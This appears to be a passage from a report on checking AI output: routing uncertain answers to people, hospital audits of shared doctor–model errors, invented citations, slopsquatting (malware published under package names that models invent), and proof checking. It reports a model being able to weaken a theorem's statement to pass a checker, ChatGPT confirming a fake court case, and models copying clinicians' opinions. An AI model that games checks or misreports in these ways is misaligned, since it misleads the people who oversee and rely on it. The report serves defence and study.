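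They also tried routing by content, with a model reading each question and deciding who should answer it. Its rules came from the earlier study, such as giving questions about social manipulation to people and questions about technical details to the AI. On average, this scored 1.1 points below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. People's strengths on one set of tasks evidently did not carry over to another.

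### When routing is worth trying

Routing again helped most clearly on web research. Sonnet alone scored 81.2% and unaided people scored 80.4%, while the best routing rule reached 86.2%. With Gemini, which scored 89.2% on the same questions, routing added almost nothing. A routing system may therefore stop being worthwhile when the operator moves to a better model.

An operator can test in advance whether sending uncertain answers to people will help, using a few hundred items whose answers are known. The model and the reviewers should answer all of them, with the reviewers working under the conditions they will have later, including any help they will get. The operator then sorts the items by the model's confidence and compares the model's accuracy with the reviewers' at each level. If the reviewers are more accurate where the model's confidence is low, routing will help, and the threshold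 should be set where their advantage no longer justifies the cost of a review. Choosing the threshold on half of the items and checking it on the other half is safer. If the reviewers are less accurate than the model at every level, the operator needs better reviewers or a different check.

### Confident errors

Routing can't correct an error the model is confident about, because no person sees it. Of the AI's 236 errors in Jain and colleagues' study, about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 were in the 1,638 answers that the system accepted. Even after people with evidence reviewed the uncertain sentences, about 167 errors remained, three quarters of them in answers nobody had reviewed.

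Raising the threshold would have sent more of those errors to people, but these reviewers would also have changed too many right answers to wrong ones. With a threshold above 0.74, sending answers to unaided people no longer worked better than using the AI alone.

On the household robot tasks, Shi and colleagues found dangerous instructions that people correctly refused but the model accepted in all five samples, so agreement between samples gave no warning. Their rule compared the model's agreement with people's agreement and favoured the model when the two were tied. This tie-breaking alone lost 39 corrections for Sonnet and 18 for Gemini.

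A confidence score that doesn't depend on agreement could catch some of these errors. Shi and colleagues trained an add-on for the small open model Qwen3.5-9B that uses a question, the model's reasoning and its answer to estimate whether the answer is right. On records of AI agents that might be carrying out a hidden task, the model gave five identical answers to 62% of the items. Across all these records, the add-on predicted errors with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.56 for agreement. However, using the add-on to route items between a person and the model did not consistently beat the better of the two.

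Until such scores improve, an operator can only learn how many confident errors are getting through by checking a random sample of accepted answers. In Jain and colleagues' study, about 8 in every 100 accepted answers were wrong. The checkers would need to be more accurate than the AI is when it is most confident, and the recruited raters were not. The researchers knew about these errors only because trained fact-checkers had labelled every sentence beforehand.

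## Measuring whether doctors and models miss the same cases

Because routing misses confident errors, an operator may prefer that a person and a model both judge every case where a mistake could be fatal. This helps a hospital most if its doctors and the model make mistakes on different patients. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser proposed in October 2026 that each hospital measure how much these mistakes overlap on its own cases before it adopts a model.

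### Sorting cases into four groups

In the proposed audit, a doctor records a diagnosis and a plan for each case without seeing the model's answer. The auditors run a fixed version of the model on the same information and score both answers against a standard they set in advance. Overall accuracy would not show whether doctors and the model miss the same cases, because two models can each be right 90% of the time while one fails where doctors fail and the other answers those cases correctly.

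The paper illustrates the method with invented figures, shown here as numbers of cases out of 1,000:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 845 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong | 80 | 15 |

The model could help with the 80 cases that only the doctor got wrong. It could do harm in the 60 cases that only the model got wrong, if the doctor deferred to it. The remaining 15 errors are *double faults*, cases that both got wrong.

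The doctor is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. The actual rate is 1.5%, so

overlap = 0.015 / (0.095 × 0.075) ≈ 2.1

If errors were independent, the overlap would be 1. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model whose overlap is above 1.2, which in this example means a double-fault rate above 0.86%. The 95% confidence interval for the actual rate is 0.9% to 2.5%, entirely above the limit, so this model fails.

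The model was still right in 80 of the 95 cases the doctor got wrong, and it would have been right in only about 88 if its errors had been independent of the doctor's. A hospital with nothing better might reasonably use it. But if the hospital multiplied the two error rates, it would expect the doctor and the model to both be wrong about seven patients in 1,000, when the true number is 15.

The overlap limit isn't enough on its own either, because a model that was wrong at random in 40% of cases would meet it. The proposal therefore also requires a minimum accuracy and sets a stricter limit on double faults in cases where serious harm is possible.

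### Why the audit needs thousands of cases

Double faults, where the doctor and the model miss the same case, are rare, so a small audit contains very few. Amoei and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 cases when about 1% of them involve serious harm, so that auditors can expect to see ten. Ten cases are far too few to show that doctors' and models' errors are independent.

If the errors are independent and occur at the rates in the example, an audit of 1,000 cases would find about seven double faults. With seven, the confidence interval for the double-fault rate would run from 0.34% to 1.44%. That range includes the 0.86% limit, so the hospital could neither accept nor reject the model. Under the proposal, it would have to examine more cases or restrict the model's use.

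A pair passes the audit only if the whole interval lies below the limit. With 1,000 cases, this requires two double faults or fewer, which an independent pair achieves in only 3% of audits. With 20,000 cases, an independent pair is expected to have 142.5 double faults and passes with up to 145, which happens 60% of the time. By the same calculation, it would need about 41,000 cases to pass nine audits out of ten.

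Few hospitals could establish the right diagnosis for that many patients. Raising the limit from 1.2 to 2 would reduce the number of cases needed to about 2,400. The hospital could then rule out only a large overlap, but it would usually get an answer.

### How much errors overlap in practice

When the proposal appeared, its authors knew of no hospital that had published such an audit of its own unaided doctors and a fixed model. None appears to have done so since, though some research studies come close.

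In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 exam-style questions each before seeing the answers of an assistant built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout. By the reported counts, the physician and the assistant were both right in 473 of the 736 decisions, only the assistant was wrong in 48, only the physician was wrong in 171, and both were wrong in 44. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about 27 times, so the overlap was 1.6 times the expected number.

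*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study. It used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors post cases for others to solve, along with 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed their five most likely diagnoses. Individual physicians left out the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models in 34% to 54%. When a model missed it, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time. These figures imply that both missed it in about 24% to 34% of cases, which is 1.3 to 1.4 times the rate expected if their misses were independent.

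Two models put the same diagnosis first more often than a model and a physician did, and the difference was especially large when both were wrong. This fits the heavy overlap between models on panels. Adding one physician's list of diagnoses improved even the combined list of all five models, although four of the five were more accurate than the average physician. The platform's editors may have left out very difficult and very routine cases, so Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in ordinary practice.

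An overlap of 1.4 reflects a stronger association than the 2.1 in the invented example, even though the number is lower. The overlap can't exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two error rates. That limit is about 2 when both parties are wrong half the time, and more than 10 in the example. The correlation between errors allows a fairer comparison. It is 0.10 in the example, 0.15 for the dermatology questions and about 0.3 for the cases on the online platform. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends reporting a correlation as well, and hospitals should probably give it more weight than the overlap.

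The suggested limit is also strict. At the example's error rates, an overlap of 1.2 corresponds to a correlation of just 0.02, far below the 0.41 that Shi and colleagues found between people and a model.

### Hard cases

A doctor's and a model's errors can overlap simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of a hospital's cases are easy, and the doctor and the model are each wrong on 2% of them. On the hard half, the doctor is wrong 17% of the time and the model 13%. Their overall error rates are again 9.5% and 7.5%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, both are wrong in 1.1% of all cases, an overlap of 1.6. The model would fail the audit although it shares no particular weakness with the doctor.

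Amoei and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for different kinds of case. In this example, that would show an overlap of 1 in each half. The hospital could also restrict the model to the kinds of case where the overlap is low. But auditors can only separate cases by differences in difficulty that they can recognise.

Zöller and colleagues found signs of such hard cases. Groups of five physicians together missed the right diagnosis in 22% of cases, and in those cases the models named it only 17% to 32% of the time. A smaller example comes from *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026), a vendor's study of 150 invented consultations in Polish. All five AI systems chose the wrong main diagnosis in eight of them. Every physician who saw the case was also wrong in seven of those eight, though physicians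 were right 57% of the time overall. The models were recent, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so better models don't necessarily remove this overlap. The answer key may also have been questionable for some of these cases.

### When the model sees the doctor's diagnosis

An audit measures the errors that the doctor and the model make when each works independently. In daily use, the doctor may read the model's answer first, or the model may be given the doctor's, and the first answer may influence the second.

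*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested both orders in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the model analysed the case first. In the other, physicians first wrote down their own assessments, then pasted them into the conversation with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's assessment.

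It often failed to do so. When the model answered second, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of 29 sampled cases (48%). When it answered first, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case in only one of 29 (3%). The researchers added this analysis after noticing the problem in the transcripts, and the samples are small, but the difference is very large. A physician who answered before the model could easily have mistaken its repetition of their diagnoses for independent confirmation.

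A follow-up suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations, first without and then with a clinician's reasoning. When that reasoning left out the right diagnosis, models listed it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro with a high reasoning budget was unaffected. Good reasoning from the clinician raised the rate by 20.4 points on average, partly because models copied the clinician's answer.

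Telling the model that the clinician was not confident recovered most or all of the lost diagnoses in the three models the researchers tested this way. A simpler precaution is to leave the doctor's opinion out of the prompt. If a model tends to conform to the doctor's opinion, Lopez and colleagues recommend that doctors get its answer before entering their own reasoning.

### When the doctor sees the model's diagnosis

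Doctors are open to the same influence, even after training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

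NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model. Physicians in the group with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 points for choosing the right leading diagnosis.

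These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so the loss on the cases with flawed advice may have been nearly twice as large. But the comparison group had correct advice throughout, and part of the difference could be because that advice helped them. The trial therefore can't show how much worse the first group did than they would have done without any advice.

Warnings about specific cases may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Some also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The trial does not separate the effects of the two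 cues, and a panel of models may catch planted errors more easily than errors its own members tend to make.

Having doctors record a judgment before they see the assistant's answer gives the hospital evidence of what they thought, but they can still abandon that judgment. Physicians in the dermatology study committed to an answer first. When they were right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the assistant's citations seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. Seeing the assistant's answers raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, still below the assistant's 87.5%.

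Judging first can also make people too reluctant to change their minds. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays of dogs with help from an image-recognition program. Those who made a provisional diagnosis first rarely revised it, and they agreed with the program less often, whether it was right or wrong. The program was more accurate than the radiologists, so they rejected some good advice as well as some bad. The extra step did not slow the work.

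Everett and colleagues also found a possible drawback to having physicians judge first. Overall scores were similar, at 85% when the model went first and 82% when the physician did, but physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. If one doctor makes the final decision alone, judging first may protect against bad advice but also lead the doctor to ignore good advice.

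### Sending disagreements to a second doctor

In the *Complementary Vulnerabilities* workflow, the doctor records a judgment in every case before seeing the model's. When the two disagree, the case goes to an independent second doctor, so the decision isn't left to the first doctor alone. For the model's judgment to be independent of the first doctor's, the hospital also has to keep that doctor's opinion out of the prompt.

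In the invented example, the doctor and the model disagree on at least 140 of the 1,000 cases, those that only one of them got wrong. Suppose the second doctor is also wrong 9.5% of the time, independently of the first. About 13 of the 140 would still end in error. Adding the 15 cases that both the first doctor and the model got wrong makes 28 errors, compared with 95 for the first doctor alone and 75 for the model alone. But doctors share errors. If the second doctor repeated half of the first one's 80 mistakes, about 61 errors would remain.

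In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the same rule on six existing sets of human and machine decisions, including skin cancer diagnosis, spotting faked videos and forecasting world events. The rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. They also show mathematically that the rule is most likely to beat both the machine and the human majority when people and the machine are about equally accurate and their decisions are not too strongly correlated.

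The referral should be automatic. In the X-ray study, radiologists who had judged first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the program. If a hospital left the choice to its doctors, it could lose many of the second opinions that make this workflow useful.

When the doctor and the model are both wrong, they can still give different answers, and the disagreement sends the case to the second doctor. Zöller and colleagues found that a physician and a model were less likely to rank the same diagnosis first when both were wrong than they were overall. The audit's four groups don't distinguish identical wrong answers from different ones, so it would help to count the identical ones separately.

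To find errors in cases where the doctor and the model agree, Amoei and colleagues recommend reviewing those with warning signs, instead of a fixed share of all cases. Some signs are specific to models: invented facts, citations that don't support the answer, agreement with an unsafe assumption in the question, and answers that change from one run to the next. Others concern the patient, such as a rare, unusual or urgent condition.

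*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) offers some support for such triggers. An automatic checker had accepted 14,274 claims in answers about European heart guidelines, and experts reviewed 100 of them without knowing how the system had rated them. Of the claims that a second checking model disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of randomly chosen ones. The experts found only five errors, all small, such as a heart-rate threshold given as 175 beats per minute instead of 170, but the difference is large enough to suggest that reviewers should start with the disputed claims.

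### Repeating the audit

An audit covers one version of a model and one group of doctors. A newer version may make fewer errors overall, but more of them on cases that doctors also miss. Doctors may also learn to rely on the model. Amoei and colleagues call such changes *complementarity drift*. They recommend regularly recounting the four groups on samples from practice, and watching for a rise in cases that both miss or a fall in the number of doctors' errors that the model catches.

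They also call for a new audit after any significant change to the model. Before buying, a hospital would need its supplier to agree to these audits and to grant it access to the system's logs and the right to test new versions before doctors use them. Named staff would have the power to suspend the model.

Repeating the audit for each new version of a model could become very expensive, because audits need thousands of cases and suppliers update their models often. A hospital can save much of the work by keeping its audited cases and running each new version on them, since the doctors' answers and the right diagnoses are already on file. It will have to keep adding new cases as the old ones gradually become less like those of current patients. The workflow already records the first doctor's unaided judgment in every case, so the hospital then has to establish only the right diagnosis.

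## Checking every citation, package name and proof by machine

The hospital audit is expensive because someone has to establish the right diagnosis for thousands of patients. But for some language model output, the right answer is already on record or a program can work it out. Public registries list the software packages that exist, law reports list court decisions, and a program can test whether each step of a formal proof follows from the steps before it. In these cases, an operator can check every item and doesn't need to guess where the errors are.

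Checking every item by machine suits models that write fluently whether they are right or wrong. Spot checks find few scattered errors, and reviewing only low-confidence output misses the confident ones. Looking up a name is quick and, unlike test-firing a bullet, doesn't destroy what is being checked, so there is little reason to look up only a sample. The output should also be checked against a source outside the model, such as a list of court decisions, because a second model may accept the same nonexistent case.

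### Citations

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers submitted a brief in 2023 that relied on six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 under a rule that long predates language models and requires lawyers to make reasonable inquiries before they file.

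Invented references get past reviewers because they look right. A model is trained on many references, so it can produce a likely author, a suitable journal and a year that fits. A copyeditor who checks the formatting and whether the source sounds plausible is checking what the model does well. These checks made sense with human writers, who seldom cite a source that doesn't exist and more often get a page number wrong.

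Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate chatbots' answers over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features, and well-formed wrong answers passed as credible. Plausible citations helped hide the errors. In the dermatology study described earlier, physicians were much more likely to give up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the assistant's wrong one.

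A program first looks up each reference in a database, using the identifier that publishers assign to an article or the volume and page where a law report prints a decision. If the database has no record, a person should check whether the reference is invented, contains a typing error, or refers to something the database doesn't cover. If there is a record, the program compares its title, authors, date and court with those in the text, which catches real identifiers attached to invented titles. Checking whether the source supports the sentence that cites it still requires reading the source.

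Checking whether a source supports a claim is much harder than looking up the reference and comparing its details. Those steps only require matching text against a record, and no record lists the claims that a source supports. A court judgment may set out an argument at length before rejecting it. A medical paper may report an effect in one group of patients that a careless writer extends to everyone. Software that makes such decisions usually relies on a language model to read the source, so the check still depends on a model even though the source is external.

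Jain and colleagues tested a fact-checking system that was right 87.7% of the time, which gives a rough idea of the accuracy to expect. Suppose a checker did equally well on a brief with 40 citations, including two that are invented and three that are real but don't support the claims they are cited for. Looking up every citation would find the two invented ones. The checker would flag about seven of the other 38, including four sound ones, and would have roughly a one in three chance of missing at least one of the three bad ones. A lawyer would still have to read the flagged cases, and should probably read any case on which the argument depends.

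Checking whether sources support a claim may be easier when the sources are few and known in advance. In the study of European heart guidelines, experts found errors in only about 2% of a random sample of the claims that an automatic checker had accepted. Checking is harder on the open web, where it is also more needed. Oliveira and colleagues cite research in which 45% of AI-generated responses contained at least one significant problem, often in their sources, and journalists found that assistants systematically misquoted or fabricated sources.

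An operator can make part of the hard step easy by requiring the model to quote the exact words it relies on and give the page number. A program can then confirm that the source contains those words. Someone still has to decide whether they support the claim, but reading a quotation and the text around it is quicker than reading a whole judgment. Quotations and search results also helped the raters in Jain and colleagues' experiments.

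### Invented software packages

Programmers usually rely on packages of code that others have published in registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A single command with a package's name downloads the package and can run its code. If a model invents a name, the command normally fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can publish malware under a name that models tend to invent and wait for someone to install it on a model's advice. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

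Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples, then checked the recommended packages against lists from the two languages' registries. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 440,445 were for packages that did not exist, with 205,474 different names among them. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

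To find out whether these were random slips, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name recurred in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts, in none for 39%, and in some for the other 18%. The names that recurred every time are, in the terms used earlier, bias errors, which a vote would not remove, and most of the others are variance errors. Restricting the models to highly probable tokens did not reduce the rate of invented names.

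The attack is practical because models repeat the same false names. An attacker can ask a model common questions, collect the false names that recur and register them. Willison describes an early demonstration in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. The researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under the name "huggingface-cli", which models had repeatedly recommended by mistake. It was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, though some downloads may have come from automated systems.

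Defenders can collect the names in the same way and put them on a blocklist. If a model gives a certain false name in a share *q* of its answers to a question, the chance that *n* queries reveal it at least once is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Ten queries have a 99.9% chance of finding a package name that appears in half of the answers, but only a 40% chance of finding one that appears in a twentieth of them. The names that are easiest to miss are also the least useful to an attacker, who needs other users to receive the same suggestion.

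A registry check and a blocklist each catch false package names that the other misses. The registry check catches any name that nobody has registered, including one that a model produces only once. As Spracklen and colleagues point out, it stops working once an attacker registers the name, because the package then exists. The blocklist still catches that name if the defenders found it first. A false name can get past both if it is rare and someone has registered it.

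### What newer models invent

Newer models still invent packages. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put Spracklen and colleagues' questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the others. The rate may well be lower for models that can search the package registry as they work, which Churilov did not test.

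In 2024, 81% of the invented names came from only one model each. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) likewise concludes that newer models tend to invent one-off names instead of the same ones. Churilov's results partly agree, since only 104 of the 2,282 invented names, fewer than 5%, were common to all five models. But those 104 names account for 2,699 of the 6,363 false mentions, about 42%. A blocklist of just those names could therefore have stopped a large part of the false recommendations, whichever of the five models a programmer used.

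PyPI already keeps a list of this kind. Churilov reported more than 100 shared names to PyPI's security team and to the security company Socket. PyPI's team found that its list of prohibited names and its naming rules blocked registration of all but 41 of the Python names. Four of the JavaScript names were also safe because they begin with an organisation's prefix, which outsiders can't publish under.

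One objection to compiling such a list is that attackers could use it too. Churilov unintentionally tested this by leaving the list of shared names in a public repository for six months. About 1% of the published names were registered during that time, the same rate as for unpublished names. The study could reliably have detected only a rise to about 10% or more, so it rules out a large increase in registrations but not a small one.

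### Why existence is a weak test

Even a simple look-up can miss invented packages or flag real ones. Churilov's earlier versions compared names with lists from 2025, which made some newer packages look invented. They also counted correct code as wrong when a package and the module inside it had different names. For instance, programmers install the image-processing package scikit-image under that name but write "skimage" in their code. After Churilov corrected these and other mistakes, every model's rate of invented packages fell by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that, across eight models, the apparent rate for Python rose from 24.7% to 32.3% if the check did not recognise modules that come with the language.

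Churilov's final procedure is a good template for other look-ups. It queried each registry in two ways, on two consecutive days, and counted a name as absent only if all four results agreed. If they conflicted, it recorded the name as unknown. It also compared the date on which each package first appeared with the date on which the model had named it. This revealed 25 names that did not exist when the models invented them but did by November 2026. A check that tested only whether a package exists would now accept all 25, at least one of which had contained malware.

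That figure of 25 leaves out false names that someone had registered before the models used them, because Churilov counted any package that already existed as real. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) also covered these, using a program that flags missing packages and ones with suspicious details. The program flagged 179 of 823 recommendations from coding models that run on a user's own computer, and half of the flagged names existed on PyPI. Some were lookalikes, such as "skimage", which is a separate entry from the real scikit-image. Others were probably false alarms, such as "taskgraph", a name Mozilla uses for one of its own packages.

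The check should therefore also look at a package's age, its publisher and any record of malware. Churilov found at least 23 names that models still suggested even though the registries had removed malware published under them. A company can go further and allow only packages on a staff-approved list. Spracklen and colleagues call this approach blunt because the list needs constant updating, but it protects against a false name that an attacker has already registered.

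Developers can also try to stop models from inventing package names. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a DeepSeek model on examples without invented names, which lowered its rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%. But its score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. Showing the model descriptions of real packages before it answered reduced the rate only to 12.2%, and having it review its own suggestions reduced it to 13.0%. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names while the model is writing them. This could stop an invented name from reaching the programmer, but a monitor that relies on the registry would also accept any name an attacker had registered.

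### How a proof checker makes retries safe

A program can use the correct packages and still do the wrong thing. Tests can reveal this for the inputs that somebody tries, while a mathematical proof can cover every input. In formal verification, someone writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then proves that the program meets it. Proof languages such as Rocq and Lean include a *proof checker*, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

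Writing these proofs used to be extremely laborious. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines for each line of code.

Language models are well suited to writing machine-checked proofs because their failed attempts do no harm. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that if a model writes nonsense, the checker will reject it and make the model try again. The checker is a small program that has itself been verified, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of getting through.

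If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts produce at least one valid proof 95% of the time. A checker can identify a valid proof even if it appears only once, but a vote would be useless here because the right answer would almost never be the most common one.

Retrying is safe only because the checker is strict. Suppose a model retries until a reviewer accepts its answer, and the reviewer accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones. The table shows the chance that the accepted answer is wrong, calculated with Aksu's formula for filters.

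| Chance that one attempt is right | Reviewer accepts 10% of wrong answers | Reviewer accepts 1% | Reviewer accepts none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| 10% | 47% | 8% | 0% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 0% |

Even a reviewer who lets through only one wrong answer in a hundred can be unreliable on hard tasks. If a model gets a task right 1% of the time, about half of the answers the reviewer accepts will be wrong, because there are so many more wrong answers to judge. Human reviewers and reviewing models both make such mistakes, so letting a model retry until a reviewer approves is risky on hard tasks.

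Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a complete proof of the theorem in Lean, which Claude wrote in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results. The original proof from the 1990s ran to 129 pages and took people months to verify. Nobody has to read the 13 million lines because the checker verifies them, and any mathematician can confirm that the one-line statement of the theorem is the right one.

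### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied this method to widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz testing, in which a small program feeds a library huge numbers of generated inputs and reports any crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project has run such tests on open-source software for years.

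A fuzz test covers only a tiny share of the possible inputs, however long it runs. Eight bytes alone allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different inputs, and trying a million per second would take more than 580,000 years. The project automatically converted the existing tests into specifications, and Claude then had to prove that no input could make the program fail. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and establish that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

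OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq. The proof for one program with 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines. A program with a fault has no valid proof of safety, so trying to prove it safe can reveal the fault. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory set aside for them.

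The new proofs took much less work than seL4's 20 person-years, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification says. Most of the new proofs establish only that a program doesn't fail in certain ways. A library that read every date as 1 January could pass, as long as it never crashed. In one case, Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows the published standard for its data format.

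The proofs also cover only code that the test programs can reach, and only programs that do one thing at a time. They apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors and run in a mathematical model of Linux. Most servers and many personal computers instead use x86 processors, which have a far more complicated instruction set. The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering the complete run of an x86 program under Linux. Both projects worked on compiled code, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being free of errors.

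### When the proof is valid and the specification is wrong

A proof checker can't determine whether someone has proved the right thing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) divides this problem into two questions: whether the mathematical model matches the actual code, and whether the specification states what people want. If a language model writes the mathematical model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reads the first two, the proof can be valid but useless.

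In one test, Claude had to write a formal description of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude's description closely matched the appendix of the research paper on which Etcd's method is based. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program.

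A small change to a statement can also make a false claim provable. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues, in which a model had to translate a deliberately wrong step, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", into Lean. The right answer is 3² × 5 = 45. The model's translation specified that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a valid theorem. In another study they cite, Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% had the same meaning as the original.

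Retrying makes this weakness more serious. For a model told to keep trying until the proof passes, weakening the statement may be easier than repairing the program. Whoever approves the specification then becomes the reviewer in the table above, with an error rate above zero. One precaution is to finalize the statement before searching for a proof. Axiom, a company that verifies cryptographic software, automatically checks that its agents have not altered the theorem. Anthropic and Theorem had a similar safeguard because they derived their specifications from existing tests.

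A fixed specification can still be wrong from the start, so people have to review it. This is far less work than reviewing the proof, but the reviewer has to know what the software is for. To prove that a task queue works correctly, for example, someone must first decide whether tasks have to leave in the order they arrived and what should happen if memory runs out. A second language model is not a safe substitute for a human reviewer. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, models that judged specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

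Reviewers can also test a specification by trying it on programs they know are broken. If it accepts a sorting program that returns an empty list for every input, it is missing the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. To test whether a mathematical model matches the code, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This catches some differences with little effort but can't prove that there are none.

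A company's announcement of a proof can easily obscure the proof's limits. In October 2025, Succinct Labs said it was working with another firm to formally verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. After a bug was discovered, Gunton (2026) wrote in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things when they call software formally verified. A buyer should therefore ask to see the theorem, its assumptions and the list of components it covers, and have someone who understands the product read them.
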